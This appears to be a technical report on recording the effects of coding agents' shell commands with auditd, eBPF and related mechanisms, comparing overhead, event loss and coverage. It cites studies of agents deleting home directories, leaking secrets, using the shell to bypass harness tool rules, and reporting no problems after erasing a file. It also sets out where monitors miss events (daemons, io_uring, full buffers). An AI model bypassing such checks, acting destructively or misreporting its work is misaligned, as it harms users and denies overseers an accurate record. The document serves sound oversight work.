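# Recording what a coding agent's shell commands do: overhead, lost events and coverage of auditd, eBPF, ptrace, file-event APIs and state diffing

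## What a record of shell effects must contain and how recorders are compared

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by calling tools. One tool reads files, another edits them, and another runs commands in the shell, the program through which an operating system accepts typed commands. The harness is the program that executes these calls and returns the results to the model; Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot each include one. The shell is the most general tool, since one command can compile a program, install packages, delete a directory or start a server. It is also the tool whose consequences the harness has the least information about. After a command finishes, the harness has the command's text, its printed output and its exit code, a number that signals success or failure. It has no list of the command's effects, meaning everything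 the command did outside its own memory: changing or reading a file, starting another program, opening a network connection, or asking an already running program to act.

Five kinds of mechanism can supply such a list. A recorder is one of these mechanisms together with the program that stores its output. The Linux audit daemon, auditd, logs operations that match an administrator's rules. eBPF runs small user-supplied programs in the operating system's kernel whenever a chosen operation happens. ptrace is the interface debuggers use to stop and inspect other programs. File-event APIs notify a program when files change. State diffing compares the files before a command with the files after it.

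Harnesses already keep partial records. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* and published the tool descriptions it gives the model. When the model edits a file with the harness's editing tool, the harness adds the file's path to a list of changed files. The description of the shell tool, bash, includes a warning that the harness "does NOT track which files the shell touched" and advice to run `git status` afterwards. It also lists things a command may do, such as create files, make network calls, install packages and run Git operations. `git status` covers only file changes inside the repository.

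OpenDev, an open-source agent, keeps a fuller log and has the same hole. As Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, explains, it stores an entry for every file that its own tools create, modify or delete, along with the earlier content, so that the user can undo the last operation with one command. But suppose the model runs `npm install`, which fetches JavaScript packages. The installer may rewrite `package-lock.json`, the file that pins package versions, and the undo log gets no entry. (OpenDev adds a shadow Git repository to catch such changes.)

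### Processes, system calls and file descriptors

The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls the disk, the network and the memory. Other programs run in user space, where the processor prevents them from controlling the hardware directly. To open a file or start another program, they make a system call, which is a request to the kernel.

A running program is a process. Each process has its own memory and a numeric process ID, and it can start other processes. When a harness runs `npm test`, it starts a shell, the shell starts npm, npm starts the test runner, and the runner may start a dozen workers. They form a process tree with the shell at its root, and any of them can delete a file.

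When a process opens a file, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small integer that stands for the open file in later calls. The call that opens the file contains its path, but the calls that write to it usually contain only the descriptor. A recorder that didn't follow the earlier open therefore can't tell from a write call alone which file changed. A child process can also inherit its parent's descriptors, so it may write to a file that it never opened itself. Network connections use descriptors too.

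System calls are a better place to record effects than command text because different commands can produce the same effect through the same system calls. For example, `rm`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove` all delete files through the same small family of calls. Recorders use this through hooks, which are points in the kernel where their code runs when a given operation happens. Each operation that a recorder reports is an event.

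### The kinds of effect

Seven kinds of effect are enough to compare recorders. The last column of the table shows whether each effect leaves a trace in the files after the command ends.

| Effect | Example | Trace in the final files |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting file change inside the project | `npm install` rewrites `package-lock.json` | Yes |
| Lasting file change outside the project | A build script edits the user's shell configuration | Yes, but outside the project directory |
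| Transient file | A compiler writes a temporary file and deletes it | No |
| File read | A build script reads the user's SSH key | No, apart from an unreliable access time |
| Process start | A test runner launches its workers | No |
| Network connection | A script sends data to a remote server | No |
| Work handed to a daemon | `docker run` asks the Docker service to start a container | Sometimes |

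Systems that undo an agent's work have the same limit. *AgentRewind* (2026), which restores an agent's workspace to an earlier state, lists what a rewind does not undo: network requests, calls to external services, and state in processes outside the workspace. *NaSh* (2025), a design for a shell that takes instructions in natural language, likewise separates file changes from calls to external APIs and interactions with other system processes.

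A command can hand work to a daemon, a background process that was running before the command and keeps running after it. The command sends the daemon a request, typically over a local socket, and the daemon does the work. If a container started this way writes to the project directory, the file change lasts, but no process in the command's tree made it. A recorder that follows only the tree can report the request at most.

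### Which effects have done harm

The best available guide to which effects matter is the study of failures in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026, as groundwork for YoloFS, a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user commits them. Of the reports, 205 came from GitHub issues. The researchers classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits that demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated impact. They labelled the first 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels.

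The impact figures come from the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports in which the relevant fact was unknown. Harmful writes, such as truncating a source file or replacing real content with placeholders, made up 44%, deletions 39% and leaks of secrets 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project: to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). One agent tried to delete a file named `~` without escaping the character, which the shell expands to the user's home directory, and deleted that directory instead.

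So a recorder that lists only changes inside the project directory would miss some or all of the harm in at least 42% of these cases, even if it recorded every such change. Extending it to the whole disk would still miss the leaks, because reading a secret changes no file. To reconstruct a leak, the record must include the file read and, ideally, the network connection that followed.

The agent's own account also cannot replace a record. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In one report, the agent erased a file and immediately afterwards said that no problems had occurred. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, but full recovery was impossible in 40% of the cases where recoverability was known.

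The counts of causes use a different base, all 290 reports, and one report can have more than one cause. In 77 reports, the shell let the agent bypass the harness's rules for its built-in tools. For example, `cat` read a file that the reading tool had blocked. In 52 reports, a filter on command text failed because the text did not determine what the command would do.

These percentages don't measure how often a session causes harm. People post what they notice and find shocking, so deleted home directories are more likely to be reported than quiet leaks. The cases that victims never discovered came from security researchers. Because the study focused on files, it also can't show how often agents do damage solely through the network or daemons.

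### Overhead, loss, coverage and attribution

A recorder costs time, and there are two ways to state how much. The first compares how long the same workload takes with and without it:

wall-clock overhead = (time with recorder − time without) / time without × 100%

A test run that goes from 40 to 44 seconds has an overhead of 10%. The ratio of the two times, 1.1 here, is the slowdown, *s*. The second measure concerns the processor:

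recorder CPU overhead = processor time of the recorder / processor time of the workload

The slowdown a recorder causes and the processor time it uses can differ widely. On a machine with idle cores, a recorder can use a good deal of processor time without delaying anything, while one that makes processes wait can double the length of a run and barely use the processor itself. Measurements of a recorder's processor time can also be too low, because a kernel hook runs inside the system call that triggered it, and the operating system normally charges that time to the workload.

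Recorders also drop events, usually because a queue fills faster than the storing program can empty it:

event loss = 1 − (events recorded / events expected)

The recorder cannot supply the number of events that occurred, so an experimenter has to know it independently, for instance by running a program that opens exactly 100,000 files. If the log contains 97,000 of those openings, the loss is 3%. This average can mislead because queues overflow in bursts. A loss of 3% over an hour may mean that nearly everything from one ten-second package installation is missing.

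A recorder's coverage is the set of effects it can report when it drops no events. If a file-event recorder watches only the project directory and a build script edits the shell configuration in the home directory, the recorder misses the edit because of a gap in coverage, not because it lost an event. A larger queue reduces loss but doesn't extend coverage. Recorders can often count the events they drop, whereas a log with a coverage gap looks complete.

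Attribution means linking an effect to the process, and so to the command, that caused it. Where events carry a process ID, this is done by noting the ID of the shell that the harness started and following parent links from each event up to it. This works only if the recorder logged process starts as they happened, because when a parent exits before its child, Linux gives the child a new parent and the live system no longer shows the original link. One lost process-start event can therefore leave every later event in that branch of the process tree with no link to the shell.

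A state diff contains no process IDs, so a file change can be attributed to a command only because it happened between the command's start and end. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, analysed 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions from one week in June 2026 and found that 93% of tool batches contained a single call and that terminal commands almost never ran in parallel. Changes made by two commands in the same session should therefore rarely be confused, but a change made by the user's editor, a second agent or a background development server could still be attributed to the wrong source.

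### How much work a recorder has to follow

Shell use is frequent in every large trace, though its share of tool calls varies by product. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) gathered the logs of 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agents, which work on public repositories in a fresh sandbox. Sessions with a log averaged 45.6 tool calls, and 37.4% of all calls were shell interaction, or about 17 per session. In Liu and colleagues' Copilot data from Visual Studio and VS Code, terminal commands were 17% of calls, or about 7 per session. Part of the difference is probably that Copilot in the editor has separate tools for builds, searches and file reads.

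Most shell calls are short, but their duration can vary widely even within one task. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The median call to Claude Code's Bash tool took less than a second. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports a single run in which a `pip install` took 171 times as long as a `sed` command.

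A few long calls take up most of the tool time. In the TraceLab data, calls of more than a minute were 4.9% of Claude Code's tool calls and 92% of its tool time; for Codex they were 3.1% of calls and 61% of time. These figures don't isolate shell commands, because they cover all tools, and Claude Code's include calls to sub-agents and questions to the user, which can also last for minutes. The Copilot traces suggest the same pattern for terminal calls alone, with a mean of 68 seconds and a median between a few hundred milliseconds and a few seconds.

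A recorder that stops as soon as the initial call returns would miss much of what long commands do. In the Codex timings, `exec_command`, the main tool for starting commands, accounted for only 33.8 of the 341.5 hours of measured execution. `write_stdin`, which waits for a running command or sends it input, accounted for 303.7 hours, so long commands evidently outlive the call that started them.

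Long calls are mostly spent on testing. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code on 144 software-engineering tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash. Bash took 80.6% of tool time with Haiku and 98.8% with GLM. Test runs accounted for 73.3% of that Bash time with Haiku and 44.5% with GLM, and package installation for about a tenth. In 85% of the Haiku tasks and 97% of the GLM tasks, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and one such streak reached 56. Test suites and installers start many processes and open many files, so the calls that take the most time probably also produce the most events.

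### From slower commands to slower sessions

A recorder that doubles the length of a test run does not double the length of a session, because the session also contains the model's generation and the user's pauses. Suppose a session lasts *T* without a recorder and spends a share *f* of that time in tools. The tools take *fT* and everything else takes (1 − *f*)*T*. If the recorder multiplies tool time by *s* and leaves the rest alone, the session lasts (1 − *f*)*T* + *sfT*. Dividing by *T* gives

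session slowdown = 1 + *f*(*s* − 1)

The value of *f* depends on what counts as the session. Zhu and colleagues report 4.8% for full wall-clock time, which includes windows left open for days; 21.2% when each idle gap is capped at an hour; and 59.8% for response time, the time between a user's request and the agent's final answer. A recorder with a wall-clock overhead of 30% (*s* = 1.3) would multiply response time by 1 + 0.598 × 0.3 = 1.18, adding about 46 seconds to the average request of 4.3 minutes. The table compares this result with those for other measured values of *f* and for a recorder that triples tool time.

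| What *f* measures | *f* | Slowdown at *s* = 1.3 | Slowdown at *s* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Copilot session with several turns (Liu and colleagues) | 0.020 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| All session time (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.048 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Session time, idle gaps capped at one hour (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.212 | 1.06 | 1.42 |
| Response time (Zhu and colleagues) | 0.598 | 1.18 | 2.20 |
| Benchmark tasks with Haiku, without start-up (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.198 | 1.06 | 1.40 |
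| Benchmark tasks with GLM, without start-up (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.349 | 1.10 | 1.70 |

Response time is the fairest base for everyday use because it is the time a user spends waiting. Averages still obscure large differences between tasks, since *f* ranged from 0 to 86% in the AgentCgroup tasks.

The formula assumes that tool time adds directly to session length, which is nearly true, as only 7.7% of tool time in the Copilot traces overlapped with a model call. It also assumes that the recorder slows all tool time equally, which is too pessimistic because some tools don't use the shell and some tool time is spent waiting. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) measured a tool share of up to 28.7% on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, and traced it to web searches and page fetches. For Codex, 18.6% of the end-to-end time of tool calls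 lay outside execution, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals explain part of it. With *f* taken from these studies, the result is therefore closer to an upper bound than to a forecast.

The formula omits two effects of recording. First, a recorder that does a fixed amount of work per command, such as scanning a directory tree after each one, adds the same delay to a `sed` as to a test suite. Half a second per command would add 8 or 9 seconds to a session with 17 shell calls. Second, a slowed command can exceed its time limit. The harness of Fan and colleagues kills a shell command after 120 seconds unless the model sets a longer limit, up to 600 seconds. A test run that normally takes 100 seconds would take 130 with *s* = 1.3, so under the default limit the harness would kill it and the agent would have to deal with a failure that the recorder caused.

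## How auditd and eBPF pass events out of the kernel, and where they drop them

A recorder can make a command exceed its time limit by doing work inside each system call or by making the process wait until the log catches up. The Linux audit system can do both. An eBPF program can do only the first, so it drops events it has no room for. This difference comes from the route events take out of the kernel.

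### One file creation in the audit system

Suppose an agent runs `touch notes.txt` in `/home/ana/project`. The `touch` process makes the system call `openat` with the flag `O_CREAT`, which asks the kernel to create the file if it doesn't exist yet. An administrator has already loaded this rule with `auditctl`, the audit system's configuration tool:

`auditctl -a always,exit -F arch=b64 -F dir=/home/ana/project -F perm=wa -F key=agent`

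The rule requests an event labeled `agent` whenever a 64-bit system call opens a file in the project directory for writing or changes a file's attributes. According to the Linux manual page *auditctl(8)*, the `perm` field selects system calls by the kind of access they request, but omits `read` and `write` because they would flood the log. The event will therefore show that `touch` opened the file for writing, but not whether it wrote anything.

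The event passes through five stages:

1. When `openat` begins, the kernel sets aside an audit context, a scratch area for this one call. As it looks up the path, it notes the file names and inodes (its internal entries for files) there. When the call ends, it compares the call with its rules.
2. The rule matches, so the kernel formats the event as text. One event becomes several records: one gives the process ID, the user and the result, and others give the working directory, the paths and the command line. A file creation typically produces about six, including an end marker.
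3. The kernel puts the records in a queue in its own memory.
4. A kernel thread called kauditd takes them from the queue and sends them to the daemon, auditd, through a netlink socket, a channel between the kernel and ordinary programs.
5. The daemon writes them to its log file, normally `/var/log/audit/audit.log`.

The kernel matches rules at the end of the call, so the record includes the outcome, and a rule can be limited to calls that succeeded.

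The comments in Faith's *audit.c*, the kernel source file that manages the queue, list low overhead as a design goal, so the kernel postpones as much work as it can until it knows that it has to produce a record. Rule matching still slows every program on the machine, including those unrelated to the agent, because with ten system-call rules, for example, each system call has to wait while the kernel evaluates them. The manual page recommends merging rules that differ only in the system call they name.

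### When the audit queue is full

Four settings determine what happens if records arrive faster than the daemon reads them.

| Setting | Kernel default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog limit | 64 records | Caps the length of the queue; 0 removes the cap |
| Backlog wait time | 60 seconds | Sets how long a process waits for space in the queue |
| Failure mode | 1 | 0 ignores a failure, 1 prints a message to the kernel log, 2 halts the machine |
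| Rate limit | 0 (none) | Caps the number of records per second |

At six records per file creation, a queue of 64 records holds ten or eleven creations. Tenable's configuration check *6.3.1.4 Ensure audit_backlog_limit is sufficient* recommends a limit of at least 8,192, enough for about 1,400 creations. A package installation can create many more files than that, so the daemon still has to keep emptying the queue while the installer runs.

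If the queue is full when `touch` has created its file, the kernel puts the process to sleep inside the system call. This gives the daemon time to drain the queue, as Arch Linux's *audit_set_backlog_wait_time(3)* explains. Once there is space, the kernel adds the record and `touch` continues. If the wait runs out, or if the administrator has set it to zero, the kernel discards the record. The patch *audit: rework audit_log_start()* shows that the kernel also prints a warning and reports the record as lost because of the backlog limit.

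The kernel then adds one to its lost counter and checks the failure mode. The record is lost in every mode, even though `notes.txt` exists. The kernel checks for space before each record, so an event can also reach the log with some of its records missing, for example with a process ID but no path.

Whether auditd slows the agent or loses events depends largely on the wait time. A longer wait loses fewer events but can delay the command more. Li and Liang's proposed patch, *audit: set wait time to zero when audit failed*, describes the worst case, in which the queue is full and no daemon is left to empty it. Every audited system call could then take 60 seconds, which made one of their machines very slow to reboot. Two such waits would use up the 120 seconds that Fan and colleagues' harness allows a shell command by default.

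The two behaviours can give very different test results for auditd. Sekar, Kimm and Aich (*eAudit*, 2024) found that it slowed their benchmarks severalfold but lost no events, while Jiang, Huang and colleagues (*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, 2023) found that it lost nearly all events under heavy load. A different wait setting would be enough to cause this difference.

The command `auditctl -s` reports the lost counter. The kernel also keeps a running total of the time that system calls have spent waiting for space. Grubb, in *audit_reset_backlog_wait_time_actual(3)*, recommends clearing this total from time to time so that new waits stand out. A harness could read both numbers before and after each command. A rise in the lost counter would mean that records are missing, and a rise in the wait time would mean that auditd delayed a system call. Both numbers cover the whole machine,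 so another program may have caused the rise.

The log can be incomplete even when the kernel's `lost` counter is zero. If the daemon doesn't accept a record, kauditd moves it to a retry queue and tries up to five more times. After that, unless an administrator enabled auditing at boot, the kernel tries to print the record to its own log and drops it without increasing the counter. The same happens when no daemon is running. The kernel's settings don't control how the daemon handles its own problems, such as a full disk. Steve explained in *What constitutes -f failure?*, on the audit mailing list, that the daemon follows the action settings in its configuration file, `auditd.conf`, in those cases.

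### The same file creation through eBPF

An eBPF recorder consists of small programs in the kernel and a reader outside it. The reader is an ordinary process that loads the programs, collects their events and writes the log. The kernel accepts an eBPF program only after checking that it will finish and stay within permitted memory.

To record the `touch` command, the reader can attach one program to the entry of `openat` and another to its exit. At entry, the first program copies the path and flags into a map, a key-value store in kernel memory. The kernel then tries to open the file. At exit, the second program checks the return value. If the call failed, it deletes the map entry. If the call succeeded, it combines the path with the process ID and the time, and writes the result to a buffer. The reader wakes up, takes the record from the buffer and appends it to the log.

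Linux offers two kinds of buffer for this purpose. The older perf buffer gives each processor core its own memory area, while the newer ring buffer is a single area that all cores share. Sharing makes better use of the memory during a burst. If a recorder divides 16 MB among 12 cores, a command that runs on one core can fill only 1.3 MB before events are lost, even if the rest is empty. The drawback of a shared buffer is that the cores must compete for access to it.

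When the buffer is full, the eBPF program can't store the record and the event is lost. eBPF has no equivalent of auditd's waiting time because an eBPF program cannot block the process that triggers it, as Trail of Bits' *Pitfalls of relying on eBPF for security monitoring (and some solutions)* (2023) points out. Only the eBPF programs' own work delays the `touch` process, however far behind the reader is.

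Some information is lost before it reaches the buffer. An eBPF program has 512 bytes of stack memory, whereas a Linux path can be 4,096 bytes long, so a program that doesn't set aside more space will truncate long paths. The program also can't read memory that the kernel has moved to disk, so if the path is there, the event arrives without it. In rare cases the kernel doesn't run the program at all, for example when too many probes on function returns are active at once. A larger buffer doesn't prevent these losses, and a count of buffer overflows doesn't include them.

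### Four types of eBPF program

The `touch` example used tracepoints, which are places in the kernel's code that its developers have marked for tracing. They include the entry and exit of system calls and change little between kernel versions. Each time execution reaches one, the kernel copies a fixed set of arguments into a record and passes that record to the program.

A kprobe program can attach to almost any function in the kernel, so it can observe steps inside a system call. The kernel replaces an instruction in the function with a breakpoint, which interrupts the processor whenever the function runs. Tracing programs attach to the same functions with less overhead, because the kernel instead patches a direct jump into the start of the function. They run at the function's entry (fentry) or exit (fexit). Kernel functions can change between versions, so kprobe and tracing programs may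 need changes too.

LSM programs use the Linux Security Modules interface, through which security systems such as SELinux allow or refuse operations. The programs observe operations like creating a file or accepting a connection, but can't always identify which system call requested them.

*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) measured all four on a 24-core machine running Linux 6.1. One workload made 50,000 web connections, another wrote 50,000 files of 512 KB, and a third ran `echo` 50,000 times. Overhead here is the average percentage increase in processor time over ten runs, so it includes the time spent running the hooks.

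Where the table gives two figures, the first is for a program at entry only, and the second is for that program plus another at exit to get the outcome. The figures for system-call hooks cover entry only.

| Hook | Program type | Attachments needed for the outcome | Network | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System call | Tracing | 2 | 0.76% | 8.12% | 1.15% |
| System call | Tracepoint | 2 | 1.43% | 8.63% | 1.22% |
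| System call | Kprobe | 2 | 1.66% | 9.10% | 1.30% |
| Security check | Tracing | 2 | 0.82%, then 1.22% | 7.01%, then 10.01% | 1.04%, then 2.04% |
| Security check | Kprobe | 2 | 1.10%, then 1.40% | 8.99%, then 12.99% | 1.10%, then 2.10% |
| Security check | LSM | 1 | 0.89% | 7.27% | 1.13% |

Tracing programs have the lowest overhead at entry in every case, but only by a small margin. Whether a type needs a second attachment makes a bigger difference. A log of effects has to leave out operations that the kernel refused, so three of the four types also need a program at exit, which roughly doubles their work per event. The LSM program needs only one attachment because Houssel and colleagues registered it last in the chain of security modules, where it runs only if all the others have allowed the operation.

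An operation that the kernel allows can still fail, for example because the disk is full. For everyday commands, few allowed operations should fail, because the most common failure, a search for a file that doesn't exist, normally ends before the kernel reaches the security check for opening it. When a compiler looks for a header in ten directories and finds it in the last, an eBPF program at the entry of `openat` runs ten times and one at that security check runs once.

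The choice of hook also accounts for part of the high overhead in the file workload. `openat` both creates files and opens existing ones, and the benchmark opened each file a second time to read it. A program attached to `openat` therefore had to examine 100,000 calls to find 50,000 creations, or 200,000 entries and exits if it also checked the outcome. The security hook for new files ran only 50,000 times. Creating a file is also slow in itself because the kernel has to set up its security label.

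These figures are for single hooks. Each test recorded one kind of event (accepted connections, new files or new processes), but a recorder for a coding agent needs to capture all three and more. eAudit, the recorder built by Sekar and colleagues, logs 80 system calls. It uses tracepoints because some distributions, including Ubuntu, did not enable LSM programs by default.

LSM programs also have gaps. Linux 6.14 has 265 security hooks compared with 407 system calls, and earlier research on Linux 4.3 found data flows, such as those through pipes, that passed no security hook. Kernel developers have since added some of the missing hooks.

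Hooks on system calls have two limits. The path a recorder reads at entry may differ from the path the kernel uses, because another thread can change the text in between. An LSM program avoids this by running after the kernel has made its own copy. A program can also submit operations through io_uring, a request queue it shares with the kernel. These operations can bypass the hooks on ordinary system calls, so auditd has a separate rule list for them.

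### Filtering before, inside and after the program

A developer's machine also runs a browser, an editor and background services, and a recorder has to separate their events from the agent's. Houssel and colleagues compared three places to do this separation. They ran two identical containers and recorded only one, so half of all events were irrelevant.

The first option is to filter before the program runs. Linux can attach an LSM program to a cgroup (control group), a set of processes that the kernel manages together, so that the program runs only for processes in that group. The second option is to run the program for every event and have it stop if the cgroup ID doesn't match. The third is to send all events to the reader and filter them there. The table gives the LSM program's processor-time overhead for each option.

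| Filter | Network | Files | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 0.69% | 7.89% | 0.45% |
| Inside the program | 0.85% | 8.55% | 0.85% |
| After the program, in the reader | 1.65% | 9.55% | 1.66% |

Filtering in the reader has the highest overhead and is the most likely to lose events, because irrelevant records take up space in the buffer. It doubled the number of records when there was one irrelevant event for each relevant one. The proportion of irrelevant events could be much higher on a busy desktop.

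A harness could place each shell command in its own cgroup, which every process the command starts would inherit. The cgroup's ID would then link an event to its command even if the recorder had lost a process-start event. Work that the command hands to a daemon would still fall outside the cgroup.

More elaborate filters are harder to move into the kernel. Falco, an open-source tool that checks system calls against security rules, does much of its filtering in the reader for two reasons, according to its documentation. A complicated filter in the kernel slows the application down, because the application waits while the filter runs. Kernel code also has access to only the raw arguments of one call and can't easily relate them to earlier events, such as the `openat` call that returned a file descriptor.

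### What it costs to hand over an event

After a program builds a record, it must put the record in the buffer and wake the reader. On a busy machine, these two steps can add far more overhead than building the record. Sekar and colleagues reduced this overhead in eAudit by batching. Each core first collects records in its own small cache, which needs no coordination with other cores. When the cache is full, the program copies its contents to the ring buffer as one message, and it wakes the reader only after several messages.

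Their model of the cost uses five quantities:

- *N* is the number of processor cores.
- *p* is the number of events that a core collects before it sends a message.
- *w* is the number of messages between two wake-ups of the reader.
- *tq* is the time it takes to put a message in the ring buffer and take it out again.
- *ts* is the time it takes to wake the reader.

Each event bears a share 1/*p* of the queueing time and a share 1/(*wp*) of the wake-up time. The buffering overhead per event is therefore

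*O* = *tq*/*p* + *ts*/(*wp*) = (*tq* + *ts*/*w*)/*p*

Batching keeps events in memory for longer. Each of the *N* caches can hold *p* events, and up to *w* messages of *p* events can be in the ring buffer before the reader wakes up. The largest number of events in memory is

*L* = *Np* + *wp* = (*N* + *w*)*p*

Both numbers should be small, but reducing one tends to increase the other. Sekar and colleagues gave them equal importance and looked for the smallest product:

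*OL* = (*tq* + *ts*/*w*)(*N* + *w*) = *N* *tq* + *w* *tq* + *N* *ts*/*w* + *ts*

The batch size *p* has cancelled out: doubling it halves the overhead and doubles the number of events in memory. Only *w* remains to be chosen. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives *tq* − *N* *ts*/*w*² = 0, and so

best *w* = √(*N* *ts*/*tq*)

The researchers estimated *tq* and *ts* by fitting the formula to measurements on two machines. The smaller machine has two cores that appear to the operating system as four, so *N* is 4.

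| | 12-core machine | 2-core machine |
|---|---|---|
| *tq* | 0.8 µs | 2.3 µs |
| *ts* | 2.9 µs | 20.6 µs |
| *O* without batching (*p* = 1, *w* = 1) | 3.7 µs | 22.9 µs |
| *O* with *p* = 100, *w* = 8 | 0.012 µs | 0.049 µs |
| *L* with *p* = 100, *w* = 8 | 2,000 events | 1,200 events |
| Best *w* | 6.6 | 6.0 |

On the 12-core machine, batching cuts the overhead per event by a factor of roughly 300, from 3.7 microseconds to about 0.01. At 3.7 microseconds per event, one core can pass on about 270,000 events a second, but parallel benchmarks can produce millions. In tests with all 12 cores busy, eAudit lost up to 60% of events without the caches (*p* = 1) and none with *p* at 18 or more.

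The exact value of *w* makes little difference. For the 12-core machine, the formula gives a product less than 1% above the minimum at eAudit's default of *w* = 8. Waking the reader for every message (*w* = 1) doubles the product. The model fits the smaller machine more closely than the larger one, where competition between the cores made the measurements noisier.

For a harness, *L* mainly affects when to read the log. If the harness reads it as soon as a command ends, the last events may still be in memory. eAudit limits how long an event can stay in a core's cache to about 17 milliseconds, so a short pause before reading should normally be enough. If the machine crashes, the events in memory are lost.

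### How fast a buffer overflows

Batching makes the reader faster, but a long enough overload will fill any buffer. The time this takes is

seconds to overflow = buffer size / (record size × surplus events per second)

where the surplus is the number of events that arrive each second beyond those the reader removes. eAudit's buffer holds 16 MB and its records average 17 bytes. With a surplus of 500,000 events a second, the backlog grows by 8.5 MB a second and the buffer overflows after 1.9 seconds. Records from Sysdig, a widely used system-call recorder, average 175 bytes. At that size the backlog would grow by 87.5 MB a second, and the same buffer would last 0.18 seconds.

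A surplus of 500,000 represents a stress test rather than a typical agent session. Compiling the Linux kernel, for instance, keeps the processor busy but makes comparatively few system calls. A buffer can absorb the burst of events when a test runner launches its workers, but if the reader is too slow throughout a one-minute test run, a buffer ten times larger only delays the loss. Jiang and colleagues also found that enlarging Sysdig's buffer from 8 to 768 MB made their test program produce events 35% more slowly.

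The reader's speed depends on how much it does with each event. Falco checks its rules in a single thread. According to rough figures from users, cited in its documentation, it can usually handle fewer than about 1,000 events per second per core but may have difficulty keeping up with more than 3,000. A reader that only writes records to disk for later analysis can handle far more.

### Remedies and what they cost

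Smaller records help at every stage. eAudit stores the event type in one byte and each number in as few bytes as it needs. It writes only the last three bytes of each timestamp, and adds a separate record whenever the rest changes. When Sekar and colleagues padded the records to Sysdig's size, wall-clock overhead rose by less than half on one or two cores, but elevenfold on 12. Reading the compact log requires a decoder.

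Prioritizing important events can shorten their wait. eAudit gives each system call a weight and empties a core's cache when the total weight of the events in it reaches a threshold. By default, a program start (`execve`) reaches the threshold alone, so it goes to the log immediately. Up to eight deletions or renames, or about twice as many file opens, can collect before the cache is emptied. Each early delivery reduces the benefit of batching.

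These weights affect how soon an event leaves the cache, but not whether the ring buffer has space for it. The recorder's developer has to decide in advance which events can be lost in an overload. For example, the recorder can reserve one buffer for process starts and file opens and send reads and writes to another. If the second buffer overflows, the log still shows which files each process opened, but no longer shows how much it read or wrote.

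Drop counters show that events were lost, but they can't recover them. Falco counts drops separately for several groups of system calls, including process creation, program starts, file opens and network connections. This is more useful than a single total because one lost process creation can break attribution, while a hundred lost `close` calls do little harm to a record of effects. The counters only increase, so a harness would have to compare their values before and after a command. A recorder can also number the events from each core. If event 103 follows event 100, two events are missing, and they occurred between the times recorded for 100 and 103.

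The remaining option is to make the process wait. Jiang and colleagues divide recorders into those that drop events under overload to protect the machine's performance and those that use as much processor time as a complete log requires. With the second kind, if one central reader processes all the events, a single busy program can slow down every other program on the machine. Their own recorder, NoDrop, makes each thread process its own events. When a thread's buffer is full, the thread pauses its normal work to process them, so the delay falls on the program that causes the events.

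On eight hardware configurations, NoDrop increased the running time of the test applications by an average of 6.58% compared with plain Linux. Programs that mainly compute, such as the compression tool 7-Zip, slowed by about 1% or less because they make few system calls. Postmark, a benchmark that creates, reads and deletes many small files, slowed the most. On single-core machines, NoDrop slowed it by 26% to 31%, compared with 96% for Sysdig, whose reader had to share the core with the benchmark. On 32 cores, NoDrop slowed it more than Sysdig did, by 19% to 21% compared with 9% to 14%, because Sysdig's reader could use an idle core while a NoDrop thread always does the work itself.

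A package installation is a workload more like Postmark than 7-Zip. Zhu and colleagues measured the share of response time that Claude Code and Codex spend on tools. At that share, response time would rise by about 12% if NoDrop slowed all of an agent's tools by 20%, and by about 4% if it slowed them by the average of 6.58%.

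## Slowdown and lost events measured on the same workloads

A recorder that drops most events can look faster than one that keeps them all. A fair comparison therefore measures slowdown and event loss together, on a workload where the experimenter knows the true number of events. In 2024, Sekar and colleagues compared six existing tools with their own recorder, eAudit, in this way.

### One program on a two-core machine

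They first set up auditd and sysdig to log the same 80 system calls on a small machine with two processor cores, 8 GB of memory and Ubuntu 22.04. These calls open, read, write, rename and delete files, start and stop processes, change permissions and use network connections. The logs included every argument except the data itself, so an entry could show that a process wrote 4,096 bytes to a file but not what it wrote.

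The researchers also tested CamFlow and ProvBPF, two research tools that track how data moves between processes and files. Both use the kernel's security hooks instead of system calls. They work only with particular Fedora kernels, so the researchers ran them in a virtual machine on the same computer.

The researchers needed simple workloads so that they could know in advance how many calls each one makes. One was Postmark, the small-file benchmark that Jiang and colleagues also used. The other was shbm, a script that starts `/bin/echo` over and over. Each ran as a single thread. If a recorder lost events, the researchers added short sleeps to the workload and ran it again until the recorder could keep up.

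| Recorder | Slowdown for a full log, Postmark | Slowdown for a full log, shbm | Recorder CPU overhead, Postmark | Recorder CPU overhead, shbm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| auditd | about 8 times | about 5 times | 654% | 359% |
| sysdig | about 3 times | about 3 times | 165% | 131% |
| CamFlow | about 16 times | about 8 times | 362% | 583% |

The CPU figures come from runs slow enough to keep loss below 10%.

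Auditd needed no added sleeps and lost nothing, because it slowed the workload enough to keep up. For sysdig and CamFlow, the slowdown came from the sleeps. Without them, the workload would run faster but the log would be incomplete. At full speed, CamFlow missed about 66% of Postmark's file creations and deletions. ProvBPF missed about 98%, and it captured a significant share only when the workload ran roughly 100 times slower.

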